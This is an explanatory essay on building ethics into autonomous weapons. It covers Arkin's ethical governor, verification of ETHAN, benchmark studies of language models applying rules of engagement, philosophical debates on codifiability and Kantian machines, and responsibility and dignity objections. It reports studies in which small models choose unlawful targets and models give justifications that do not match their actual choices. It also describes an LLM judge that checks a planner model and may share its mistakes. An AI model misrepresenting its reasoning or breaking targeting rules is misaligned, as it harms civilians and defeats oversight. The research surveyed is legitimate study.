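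Arkin's team also built a component that compares the actual damage from each strike with the robot's forecast and adds to a score. The team called this score "guilt" but made clear that the robot feels nothing. As the score rises, the robot loses the use of its most destructive weapons. At 100, the maximum the team set, it may not fire at all until people have reviewed the mission.

In one simulation a bomb that should have harmed no civilians killed two and badly damaged a building. The formula added one point for each death, 50 because the casualties exceeded the level allowed for that target and 25 because the damage did too. It then multiplied the total by 0.75, a factor that reflected the mission's importance:

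0.75 × (2 × 1 + 50 + 25) = 57.75

The team chose these numbers only as placeholders, but they show how much a designer can decide by choosing weights. The deaths contributed 1.5 points, and nearly all the rest came from exceeding the permitted level of harm. The multiplier would be smaller in a more important mission, so the robot could make more such mistakes before it lost its weapons.

### Recognition and proportionality

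The most common criticism is that the governor depends on a recognition system that may not exist. Arkin and colleagues conceded that accurate recognition was beyond the technology of the time in most combat situations. They expected machines to become better at it than people eventually, because robots would have faster processors, more kinds of sensor and data from many viewpoints across a network. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* notes that the hope placed in networked data rests on a belief that information technology would dispel the uncertainties of war, and that this belief is now in question.

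Some recognition tasks are much easier than others. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a large red cross on a roof, and argues that a drone of Arkin's design would not have fired on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which US forces bombed in October 2015. That is plausible if the drone had the hospital's coordinates or could see its markings. The case is a good argument for automatic checks against a list of protected sites, which could also help a human crew, but it doesn't show that a drone could tell a farmer from a fighter.

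The certainty threshold helps only when the recognition system gives doubtful identifications a low score. If it labels a farmer as a fighter with a score of 0.97, the governor can carry out every later step correctly and the drone will still kill him. Missing information is also dangerous, because a prohibition blocks an attack only when the evidence shows that its condition is true. An unmarked clinic that nobody put on the map would not trigger the rule protecting hospitals. The robot holds fire when a target's identification as an enemy is uncertain, but not when it lacks information about what is nearby.

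Proportionality is harder still. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, concludes that no known governor could work out whether an attack is proportionate. Arkin's design avoids most of the problem by having a person rate the target's military importance. The prototype then looked up how much harm that rating allowed. In its illustrative table, a rating of 1 out of 5 allowed no collateral damage, and a rating of 5 allowed even the highest level. An officer could therefore remove this limit on civilian harm by giving a target the top rating, although the separate prohibitions would still apply. A rating can also go out of date, since a bridge that matters greatly during a retreat may matter little an hour after the last troops have crossed.

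Arkin's main reply is to keep the missions narrow. He told Weng that nobody could capture all the laws of war in code, so engineers should include only those that matter for a particular task, such as countering snipers or clearing a building. He would confine the robots to high-intensity wars between states and keep them out of counter-insurgency, where fighters mix with civilians. These limits make the design much easier to defend, although clearing a building is a surprising example, since civilians often shelter indoors. They also leave open whether any set of rules could be complete, even for a narrow mission.

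It is not clear whether the Pentagon ever used the idea. Arkin told Hyman that researchers hand in such a project and "get little or no feedback".

### Verification and later designs

Arkin's governor can always obey its prohibitions by doing nothing, but that option isn't available to an aircraft with a failing engine, which will come down somewhere. The ETHAN system, which Louise Dennis and others described in 2016, was built for such emergencies in unmanned aircraft. A planner generates several plans and labels each with the principles it would violate, such as "do not collide with people". ETHAN ranks the violations by seriousness and selects the plan with the least serious one.

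The researchers then used model checking, in which a program tests whether a property holds in every possible state of a system. Dennis and Fisher report that this verified ETHAN would violate a principle only when every other available option was worse. The result is much stronger evidence than a few successful simulations, but it covers only ETHAN's reasoning. If the planner labels a crowded field as empty, ETHAN will follow its policy correctly and land on the crowd. Nallur adds that the method assumes designers have foreseen the context in which the system will operate.

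A proposal from 2026 would replace the yes-or-no veto with a graded correction. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, designed it for autonomous systems in general, and particularly for groups of machines whose individually acceptable actions add up to an unacceptable result. A swarm of drones that each take a small risk of hitting a civilian has the same problem. Their software keeps a running total of violations and adjusts each proposed action by choosing the one that minimises

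(distance from the original action)² + η × (size of the violation)

where η is a number that sets how heavily violations count. Suppose a drone's control software proposes to fly 10 kilometres into a forbidden zone, and each kilometre inside counts as one unit of violation. With η at 4, the corrected route still goes 8 kilometres into the zone. The drone stays out completely only if η is at least 20. Below that figure, the formula treats the rule as a cost to weigh against the original plan, and so it is no longer a constraint in the deontological sense.

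Arkin himself has moved towards judging weapons before anyone deploys them. With funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, he, Wagner and colleagues propose in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* to run a weapon through many simulated versions of a mission and score it. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means it meets the legal minimum, as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers mark improvements on that minimum, and letters mark ethical abilities beyond it, such as active efforts to reduce civilian deaths. One test mission is the 2009 convoy between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi. The score could help a commander choose between weapons, but it describes performance in simulation and would not stop a bad shot in the field.

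Another recent design gives the software a smaller job. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a "legal interlock" that refuses any engagement outside the mission plan. It also proposes keeping a record of who authorised each engagement. The commander and a legal officer remain responsible for judging distinction and proportionality. If the weapon loses its communications link, it works from the last information it received, within limits set in advance. The commander then faces the difficulty that the ICRC raised about judging strikes in advance.

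### Language models and rules of engagement

Arkin's team had to translate each rule into a logical condition by hand. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can process rules of engagement in the wording officers use. Several groups have tested how well such models recall and follow military rules.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, US rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations. Average accuracy ranged from about 81% to 95%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, both now well out of date, scored highest. The questions mostly test whether a model can recognise a rule. One describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians for a significant military advantage, and the correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. A model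 can answer this correctly without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive. *ARMOR 2025* also counts every refusal as a failure. That makes sense for an adviser, but for a weapon, refusing would usually be a safer error than attacking wrongly.

Models do worse when they have to choose what to do. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with complications such as human shields and military targets next to protected buildings. The leading closed models mostly complied with the law, but small models that can run on battlefield hardware broke it at rates approaching 70%. Asking models to reason explicitly before answering reduced violations, while compressing them to save memory made them perform much worse. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), all three models tested chose civilian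 objects as targets in simulated crises, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. The results for small models matter most for autonomous weapons, because a drone that has lost its communications link has to rely on whatever model it can carry.

One way to control such a model is to have a second model check its plans. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which drones and ground robots guard a checkpoint with four gates. When a command arrives, the software searches a file of rules, including rules of engagement, and gives a language model the three that most resemble the command. That model writes a plan, and a second model, the "judge", checks it against the rules. For example, an order to send every machine to the east gate conflicts with a rule that at least one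 must stay at each gate.

The researchers tried four small models on ten commands. Gemma-2B succeeded on all ten, LLaMA-3.1-8B on seven or eight depending on how strictly they scored it, and Qwen-2.5-7B did worst. Ten commands are too few to establish much, since a system that fails on a quarter of commands would still get ten in a row right about one time in 18. The design also has two weaknesses that Arkin's governor does not. The governor checks every active prohibition, while this software passes along only three rules, so it could leave out a crucial one that shares few words with the command. The judge is the same language model as the planner, with different instructions, so it may well repeat the planner's mistakes.

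*Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) describes a system that uses defending drones to stop hostile ones. Conventional control software normally keeps each defender a safe distance from the intruder. A general-purpose language model with no special training assigns each defender a role and gives a one-sentence reason. If the role is "neutralize", the control software lifts the distance limit so that the drone can ram the intruder. Mistakes are less serious because the targets are machines. In Arkin's design, people decided before the mission which constraints would be active, whereas in this system the language model can lift one for an individual drone each time it updates the plan.

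## Whether the rules can be settled in advance

Arkin's answer to the complexity of the law of war was to program only the rules that a narrow mission needs. Some philosophers think even that would fail because morality isn't codifiable, meaning that nobody can write down everything it requires as a set of rules fixed in advance. If they are right, a better ethical governor won't solve the problem, since its stored rules will always leave something out.

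### The argument against codifiability

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser put this objection in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). The philosopher John Danaher sets it out in steps in *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015):

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
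3. Therefore an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

This is an argument against the weapons only if whatever selects targets in war must be able to exercise moral judgement. Purves and his co-authors take that premise from just war theory, the tradition about when and how people may fight, which they read as requiring the actors in a war to be moral agents.

The first premise rests on the view that computers follow step-by-step instructions from their designers, so a machine can make moral judgements only if someone can spell out how to make them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that no list of instructions could reproduce the tacit knowledge people use to make decisions.

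To support the second premise, Purves and his co-authors cite John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that applying a moral code mechanically would seem wrong in some cases, however carefully the code was drawn up. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement depends on general principles at all. On his view, a fact that counts in favour of an act in one situation may count against it in another. Guards at a checkpoint usually have reason to be suspicious of a man running towards them, but if shells are landing behind him, his running suggests that he is a frightened civilian.

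Most philosophers who believe in general principles accept that applying them takes judgement. Kant pointed out in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that a rule for applying rules would itself need applying, so at some point a person simply has to see that a case falls under a rule. This is a more serious difficulty for programmers than McDowell's, because adding more rules doesn't help.

Purves and his co-authors want an objection that would hold for every future machine, whatever its sensors and software. Danaher thinks they are too confident. He finds it plausible that morality can't be codified but isn't certain, and he notes that claims about what AI can never do tend to turn out false. He also doubts the premise that a machine would need a list of moral principles, because it might learn from examples instead.

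The added premise can also be challenged. Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) cites the Harpy, which searches a limited area for enemy radars. People set the weapon's goals, and it doesn't need to choose moral principles. Robert Sparrow, a critic of autonomous weapons, concedes in *Robots and Respect* that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually acknowledged. A weapon that attacks radars in an empty desert may need only a few rules, because the people who send it have already made the difficult judgements. The argument against codifiability is much stronger for weapons that have to tell people apart.

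### Difficulties in following a written rule

Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, asks what it would take for a machine to follow existing laws. He finds that the rules differ in kind, use vague words, and can't be applied one at a time.

A computer command is completely specific, while the rule "treat people with respect" covers many situations. Most laws fall somewhere in between. Some forbid or require an act, and others permit it. A permission is awkward to program because it doesn't specify when the machine should use it.

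In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer discusses soldiers who had a lawful target in their sights and did not want to shoot. One was the English poet Robert Graves, who saw a German soldier bathing during the First World War. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German. The law permitted the shot, since a soldier doesn't gain protection by putting down his weapon to wash, but did not require it. A programmer would therefore have to decide in advance, without guidance from the law, what an autonomous weapon should do about bathing soldiers.

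Vague words cause a different problem. Additional Protocol I requires forces at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Schieman points out that this rule can be very strict or very lax depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets, and that communities may differ over what is reasonable. The Protocol's rule on surrender has the same weakness, because it protects a fighter who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". Suppose a man drops his rifle and raises one arm, but the other hangs at his side because it is broken or because he is hiding a grenade. Whether the weapon may shoot him depends on what counts as "clearly", which a camera cannot measure.

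Rules also have to be read together. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously", and Schieman notes that lawyers have generally taken this to ban assassination, which few readers would guess from the text. He also describes a conflict between the Geneva Conventions, which protect marked medical vehicles, and rules of engagement, which have often let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles that seemed to be carrying the wounded. Commanders allowed this because fighters were using unmarked vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. Such an attack could be lawful and still defeat the purpose of the protection, which is to help the wounded.

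Suppose a ten-year-old boy is carrying a box of ammunition to a machine-gun crew. Supplying a gun in action would generally count as taking a direct part in the fighting, so he would lose a civilian's protection. But the law also gives children special protection, and the crew may have forced him. A soldier might fire a warning shot, or wait and attack the gun after the boy has left. A programmer could forbid attacks on anyone who looks younger than 15. But the software would have to estimate age from clues such as height, and a commander who learned of the rule would have a reason to send more children.

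Making the weapon's rules stricter than the law is a simple solution to all three cases. The weapon could spare the bather, treat any possible surrender as genuine and never fire at a child. The cases therefore don't prove that acceptable rules are impossible, but they do suggest that the rules will be cruder than good judgement. That is tolerable only where holding fire by mistake does little harm.

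### Conflicting duties and the default of holding fire

The British philosopher W. D. Ross gave the standard account of conflicts between duties in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He held that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, helping others and not harming them. He called these prima facie duties because each is binding unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. If you have promised to meet a friend and come across a car crash on the way, you should probably stop and help. The promise still counts, so you owe your friend an explanation.

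Ross thought the duty not to harm was generally stricter than the duty to help, but he offered no complete ranking. In his view, a person has to study the situation and form an opinion about which duty matters more. That is sensible advice for a person, but it doesn't settle what a programmer should make the software do when a rule to protect a convoy conflicts with a rule not to damage a clinic. The weapon will do something, even if it only keeps flying, so it needs a ranking of its rules, a method of weighing them or a default.

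A fixed ranking is the easiest of these to check. *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (Ulgen, 2017) cites German guidelines for self-driving cars that put human life above animals and property, and forbid the car to choose between people by age, sex or physical condition. The guidelines tell the car to hit a dog rather than a child, but not which of two people to hit. A strict ranking can also give absurd results, because the smallest breach of a higher rule outweighs the largest breach of a lower one. If "do not damage a clinic" ranks above "protect this convoy", the weapon must let everyone in the convoy die rather than crack a window in an empty clinic.

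Della Foresta (2020) prefers consequentialism as a basis for machine ethics and discusses moral conflict as a problem for deontology. A consequentialist machine can score every option on one scale and choose the highest. But it would also sacrifice a civilian's life for large enough gains, which a deontological constraint is supposed to prevent.

Most designers, including Arkin, have the weapon hold fire when its rules do not clearly permit an attack. Deontologists have a good reason to favour this default. If the weapon holds fire by mistake, the enemy may kill someone, but if it fires by mistake, the people who sent it have killed someone themselves.

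The default is harder to defend when those people also have a duty to protect. Suppose an army withdraws its soldiers from a refugee column and promises that an armed drone will guard it. A man on a ridge is firing towards the refugees. The drone calculates a 90% probability that he is one of the attackers, but its threshold for firing is 95%, so it holds fire. If the 90% is accurate, there is a one in ten chance that he is somebody else, perhaps a villager shooting back at the attackers, and a nine in ten chance that the drone is letting an attacker continue. The refugees may have stayed in the column because of the army's promise, so the army has done more than miss a chance to help strangers.

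Lowering the threshold would save some refugees and kill some villagers. Asking a human operator would be better if the drone has a working link and the operator can answer in time. Otherwise, the army should avoid promising protection that depends on the drone. The right default also depends on the weapon's job. A ship's defensive gun that holds fire whenever the target is uncertain may let a missile reach the crew.

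Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue that there are moral choices no program could resolve. In the first of their variations on the trolley problem, every option harms someone. In the next two, a right option exists but nobody could recognise it, in one case because a would-be saboteur may change her mind and in the other because the switch she is pulling has rusted solid.

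In their last case, which concerns only computers, the saboteur has written software for the railway switch and hands over the code. A robot must hold her if the code could ever send a train into the workers, and release her if it could not. All the facts are available and one choice is right, but no algorithm can choose correctly for every possible program. The proof builds on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. An infallible checker can't exist, because someone could write a program that ran the checker on its own code and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted.

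The proof is sound, but its practical importance is limited. Englert and colleagues do not claim that a human guard would do better, and a drone rarely has to analyse arbitrary software before it fires. The robot could also avoid the worst mistake, releasing a saboteur, by holding the engineer until it had proved the code safe, though it might then hold an innocent engineer forever. A weapon that holds fire when in doubt similarly accepts one kind of error to avoid a worse one.

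### Deriving rules from Kant's test

A machine could work out moral rules instead of storing a list of them. Kant's formula of universal law looks suitable because it is a procedure for testing a maxim, the principle on which someone proposes to act. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011, first published in 2006), Powers considers three ways a computer might apply this test.

The simplest test is for consistency. The machine rewrites the maxim as a law for everyone and checks for a contradiction. For example, a commander might fake a surrender to set up an ambush. The law "Everyone who wants an ambush fakes a surrender" contains no contradiction by itself. One appears only if the machine is also given the fact that people stop believing signals that are usually false. A pure consistency test would therefore reject very few maxims.

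Powers's next version adds commonsense practical reasoning by giving the machine background knowledge and general rules that allow exceptions, such as "a man with raised hands is surrendering". If the machine then sees a grenade in one of his hands, it has to withdraw that conclusion. Logicians call this reasoning nonmonotonic because new information can cancel earlier conclusions. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, reports Powers's worry that it is unclear how to state principles with exceptions in a form a machine can compute. Someone also has to supply the background rules, which brings back part of the list that the test was meant to replace.

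In the version Powers calls coherency, moral deliberation resembles belief revision: the machine compares a new maxim with those it already accepts and adjusts the set until everything fits. Suppose it accepts "spare anyone helping the wounded" and then considers "attack anyone recovering enemy weapons". The two rules conflict when a man is doing both. The machine could restore coherence by changing either rule, but coherence alone doesn't show which one to change, and a thoroughly brutal set of rules can also be coherent.

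Ryan Tonkens objected in 2009 that building a Kantian machine would itself violate Kant's ethics. White presents this as a dilemma in *Autonomous Reboot*. A true Kantian agent must be rational and free, including free to act wrongly. If engineers succeeded in building one for their own purposes, they would be treating a moral agent merely as a means. If they failed, the machine would always need human direction. Tonkens adds that a military robot of the usual kind "could not withhold gunfire when it is given sound orders", so it would lack the freedom that Kant thought essential to morality.

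White replies that creating a free artificial agent need not violate the categorical imperative, and argues that such an agent should have rights like ours. This might rescue the general project, but it would be little use to an army, because a machine with the dignity of a person could refuse to fight and would have as strong a claim as a conscript not to be used as a tool. Tonkens's objection has much less force against a weapon that only runs Kant's test as a calculation. Bellaby (2021) argues in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents because their coding restricts them. If so, the engineers do not wrong the weapon, and they remain responsible for what it does.

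Programmers have since automated parts of the test. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) wrote it in about 100 lines of code for Isabelle, a program that checks and finds logical proofs. A maxim consists of the circumstances, the act and the goal. The software prohibits a maxim if the act would no longer achieve the goal once everyone adopted the maxim. It proves that lying is wrong, given the assumption that nobody believes a statement when everyone lies about it. It permits joking, because a joke can amuse people who don't believe it.

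The program also handles a famous problem for Kant, in which a murderer comes to your door and asks where his intended victim is. If everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing them, so the lie seems to fail the test. Singh follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who points out that this murderer is hiding his purpose and assumes you don't know it. The maxim is then one of lying to a liar, which the program proves is permissible. The result is impressive, but much of the moral judgment went into choosing that description, which a person did before the program ran.

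Singh acknowledges a related weakness, the tailoring objection. A man called John Doe could adopt the maxim of lying for money whenever one's name is John Doe. The maxim passes the test because too few people share the name for their lies to destroy trust. A commander could similarly justify a fake surrender "at this bridge, on this date". To prevent this, someone has to tell the program which circumstances are morally relevant, and Dancy would say that no rule can specify them.

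Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, avoids tailoring by leaving circumstances out. A maxim contains only an act and a purpose. Olson's aim is to do without built-in moral rules, since a machine told only "do not harm" would forbid a surgeon to cut into a willing patient. His system turns the maxim into a universal law by replacing particular people with variables. For a fake surrender, the law would look like this:

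∀a [Wills(a, GainsGround(a)) → ∃b Does(a, FakeSurrender(b))]

If everyone who wanted to gain ground faked a surrender, nobody would believe one. If the machine has this information, it can infer that the trick would fail and is therefore forbidden.

This test works well for tricks that depend on trust, but it is harder to apply to killing. Olson explains that murdering for money fails the test because, if everyone did it, somebody would murder you for the same money. The same reasoning seems to forbid shooting an enemy soldier to gain ground, since he would shoot you to keep it. A weapon following this reasoning could never fire. To separate lawful combat from murder, the machine would need to check whether there is a war, whether the man is a fighter and whether he has surrendered. If a programmer writes these facts into the maxim as circumstances, tailoring the maxim becomes possible again.

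McDonald examines a design proposed by Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson, in which neural networks would supply the facts and logical principles the ethics. An act would have to be possible if everyone had the same plan, produce at least as much good as any alternative, and be compatible with other people's plans. McDonald imagines a society in which everyone agrees that self-driving cars may swerve into a smaller group of pedestrians to save a larger group of passengers. The policy passes all three tests, yet it uses the pedestrians merely as a means. The requirement of compatible plans also seems too strict for war, because shooting someone almost always conflicts with that person's plans.

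McDonald recommends Kant's formula of humanity instead, but doubts that a machine could tell when someone is treating a person merely as a means. In 2022 he also doubted that machines could imagine a world in which everyone followed a given plan. Language models can now describe such worlds easily. But the verdict depends on how the act is described, and how to choose the right description remains unsolved.

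### Rules a weapon generates for itself

A learning system might produce its own rules from experience, without any list or test from its designers. Ulgen argues that such rules could not meet Kant's standard, which requires a moral rule to be "public and shareable". Other people must be able to understand the rule, and their judgement of it must count as much as its author's. A weapon that develops rules beyond its original design would be unpredictable, so nobody could assess the rules before it acted on them. Ulgen compares such rules to Kant's hypothetical imperatives, which depend on what somebody happens to want. Alternatively, people could write the rules and limit the machine to predefined tasks in places where they can contain any harm.

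The objection is convincing about the openness of rules but less so about their origins. Kant's test applies to the content of a rule, and a good rule doesn't become a bad one because a machine produced it. If the software could output an accurate statement of the rule, people could examine it, improve it and adopt it as their own. But a neural network stores what it has learned as a huge collection of numbers, and any sentence describing them may be inaccurate. Ulgen's standard also counts against many rules that people write, since governments usually keep their rules of engagement secret.

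### Soldiers also follow written rules

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that soldiers face the same problem. Armies give them manuals, orders and summaries of the rules of engagement, and punish them for breaking the rules. MacIntosh (2014) argues that law and morality already resemble automata in structure, and that since machines can lack human biases, we should automate the enforcement of law as far as possible. In the published version of the article, MacIntosh (2016) distinguishes the idea that law consists of unambiguous rules whose application is never controversial from the idea that applying law takes judgement. The comparison with soldiers works well if the rules are unambiguous, but if applying them takes judgement, it leaves out what soldiers contribute, such as the sense that a man with one raised arm might be hurt.

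A stronger form of the reply compares results. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the situation, and a machine with no moral judgement that picks the wrong target 5% of the time. Preferring the soldier seems perverse. Purves and his co-authors concede that a machine might make fewer factual and practical mistakes, and rely on a separate argument about acting for the right reasons.

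There is also a problem with the comparison itself, because an average can hide where the mistakes occur. Suppose the machine is wrong in 2% of ordinary cases and in 50% of unusual ones, and one case in 16 is unusual. Its average is then 5%:

(15/16 × 2%) + (1/16 × 50%) = 5%

In a town where half the cases are unusual, the same machine would be wrong 26% of the time. The soldier would do better if his error rate stayed at 20%. A commander needs to know the error rate for the place where the weapon will be used, and for a new kind of battle that rate may not have been measured.

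### Trained models without explicit lists

Trained models have weakened the argument against codifiability more than any philosophical reply has. A language model learns from examples and can discuss an ambiguous surrender even if no programmer has listed the possible gestures. The argument's first premise now looks false if it means that machines need their principles spelled out. Someone still has to choose the examples and decide which answers to reward, but that person doesn't need a complete moral theory.

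Schieman has some sympathy with this reply. If a machine reliably acted as the law requires, everyone in a war might be better off, even if the machine had no explicit version of the law. But he worries that it would learn only something close to the law. "Never target civilians" and "other things being equal, do not target civilians" lead to the same behaviour in nearly every training example. They differ in the rare case where killing a civilian would bring a large gain, and only the first is a constraint. He also wrote that trained systems coped badly with cases unlike their training data. Models have since become much better at unfamiliar tasks, so that point is somewhat weaker, but the difference between the two rules remains.

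Asking a model which rule it follows may not reveal the rule it acts on. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 language models on moral dilemmas and graded their explanations by stage of moral reasoning. Some models gave advanced justifications for choices that matched a much lower stage. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which the quality of a model's moral reasoning fell substantially when researchers changed the language or wording of the question. Those studies, from 2023 and 2024, tested models that are now old, but an army would still have to check a new model for the same fault.

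An engineer could add a fixed veto like the one in Arkin's governor. The rule against attacking civilians would then be absolute, but the system would still rely on its training to identify civilians. Testing can limit the risk of violations but not remove it. If a model breaks a rule in none of 3,000 independent trials, its true violation rate is below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. That figure applies only to situations like those in the trials, and few test sets will include many cases such as a boy carrying ammunition to a machine gun.

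## The rule that no machine may decide to kill

Many people would object even to a drone that never attacked a civilian and always recognized a surrender. Skerker and colleagues classify an objection as deontological if it would count against the weapon even when using it gave the best outcome, meaning that the just side won with the fewest casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and its own troops.

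Several familiar worries fail the test because they are predictions about results. Hackers might take over the weapons, for example, or leaders might go to war more readily if none of their soldiers could die. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus worries that a machine army would never refuse to fight an unjust war. Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, accepts that this danger is real but classes the worry as consequentialist. The survey in *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) likewise measures opposition on principle separately from doubts about performance.

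An argument against autonomous weapons can also be checked against older weapons. Artillery shells, cruise missiles and landmines kill people whom nobody has judged individually. An argument that applies to them too may still be correct, and many states have given up anti-personnel mines. But it doesn't show that autonomy is what makes a weapon wrong.

### Responsibility for the deaths

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by a very sophisticated AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine understood the situation and had a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should stand trial instead. His argument runs roughly as follows:

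1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody whom others can justly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible, because a machine that learns makes choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because the machine chose its own targets.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
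5. Therefore it is wrong to use the machine in war.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He thinks an army owes its enemies at least this much, that someone accepts responsibility for killing them. He also thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. On the fourth premise, he grants that people could lock up or destroy a robot. But he argues that this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move people to pity, and a robot that could suffer like that would have as strong a claim to protection as the soldier it replaced.

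The argument applies only to machines that act on something like reasons of their own, so it covers fewer weapons than the article's title suggests. Sparrow accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 resembled artillery. A gunner knows that some shells will land off target and is responsible for the decision to fire, and the same holds for someone who launches a cruise missile. He thought anti-personnel mines were worse, because nobody takes responsibility for who they kill. The Zaporizhzhia drone is probably like artillery, because it recognised a few kinds of object and the people who sent it to a gas station can answer for that.

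Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to blame. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison to argue against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa. Kony and his adult lieutenants are plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Simpson and Müller accept that responsibility gaps can occur in civilian life. If the parents of the two ten-year-olds who murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993 could not have foreseen it, perhaps nobody was fully responsible. But people who arm a child and lead him into battle know what is likely to happen, and so do people who launch an armed machine.

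*The Start Button Problem* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion more directly, arguing that the commander had control because she could have chosen not to activate the weapon. Sparrow had already considered blaming the officer, but thought it might be unfair because choosing to switch on a machine differs from choosing what it does next. How unfair it is depends on what she knew. If the manufacturer had warned her that the machine might massacre prisoners, launching it was reckless. If years of testing had given no hint of this, it would be wrong to convict her of murder, and there might be nobody else to blame.

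Simpson and Müller accept that nobody will be to blame for some deaths, as is already true of bridge collapses. The driver is responsible if a 7-ton truck brings down a bridge marked for 5 tons, and the builder is responsible if the bridge falls because the concrete had too much sand in it. But if the bridge falls in a flood that engineers expect once in 300 years, it may be nobody's fault, because a stronger bridge would have wasted money that was needed elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability a tolerance level. A single failure may not show whether a product meets its level, just as one patient's hallucinations don't show whether a malaria drug causes them in more than one patient in a thousand. They conclude that the crucial question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and they expect some autonomous weapons will.

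*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. An army may be able to close some of these but not others. For example, it could give a full public account of a wrongful strike even if nobody deserved prison for it. The same paper cites Danaher's view that a gap can sometimes be welcome because it spares people the burden of a tragic choice. That would help the officer but not the victim's family.

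It is also unclear why it should matter that nobody would be to blame for a perfect weapon's crimes if it never commits any. Sparrow can answer that his first premise covers lawful killings as well as crimes. But then war crimes are no longer the main issue, and the argument depends on what respect for an enemy requires.

### Human dignity

Many campaigners defend this rule by appealing to human dignity. They argue that every person has a worth that makes it wrong to treat them as a thing. On this view, a machine cannot understand that worth, so anyone who lets a machine decide whether a person dies treats that person as a thing, which is wrong however few people are killed.

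Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, reviews the main versions of the argument. Christof Heyns, who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, argued that a decision to kill made without human deliberation is arbitrary and that the victim has no chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity. He added that the weapon harms the dignity of the people in whose name it kills, since they lose the chance to make a moral decision. Peter Asaro argues that legal rules need interpretation and so presuppose a human who considers the evidence before taking a life. Ulgen's Kantian version includes the objection that one side's fighters are safe while their targets face more danger, though this applies just as much to cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones.

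The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher objects that people often use "dignity" to express disgust or to repeat that something is wrong. He would reserve the word for violations of basic rights, such as severe humiliation. He considers only the dignity of civilians, because soldiers are active players in war. He thinks unpredictable weapons might terrify civilians badly enough to violate their dignity, but so might missiles and piloted drones. Zając accepts this definition of dignity but thinks Birnbacher is wrong to leave soldiers out. An enemy who kills a soldier by treachery, or in a way that causes needless pain, wrongs him even though he is a lawful target.

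Zając replies to Heyns that a process that reliably reaches the decisions a legal expert would reach cannot be arbitrary, whatever goes on inside it. He adds that the machine does not introduce a new attitude, since human soldiers in combat also treat each other as threats and seldom have time to do more. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch holds that whoever takes a life must truly understand its value. Zając replies that few soldiers in history have met this standard and that nobody could check whether they had. He thinks soldiers have a right to be treated in certain ways by their enemies, but no right to have their enemies think about them in a certain way.

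In *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics*, published in Ethik und Militär, the ethicist Bernhard Koch proposes a more modest requirement, that whoever kills should at least be aware that the victim is a human being. He argues that a machine without consciousness cannot have this awareness, so killing a person is no different to it from moving a pile of stones. Haiden (2025) frames the whole problem in similar terms in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*. Koch admits that his argument is shaky and rests on intuition. He also warns campaigners about the charge that autonomous weapons reduce people to data points, because other military systems do so too, and the armies that use them are unlikely to agree that they have been acting wrongly.

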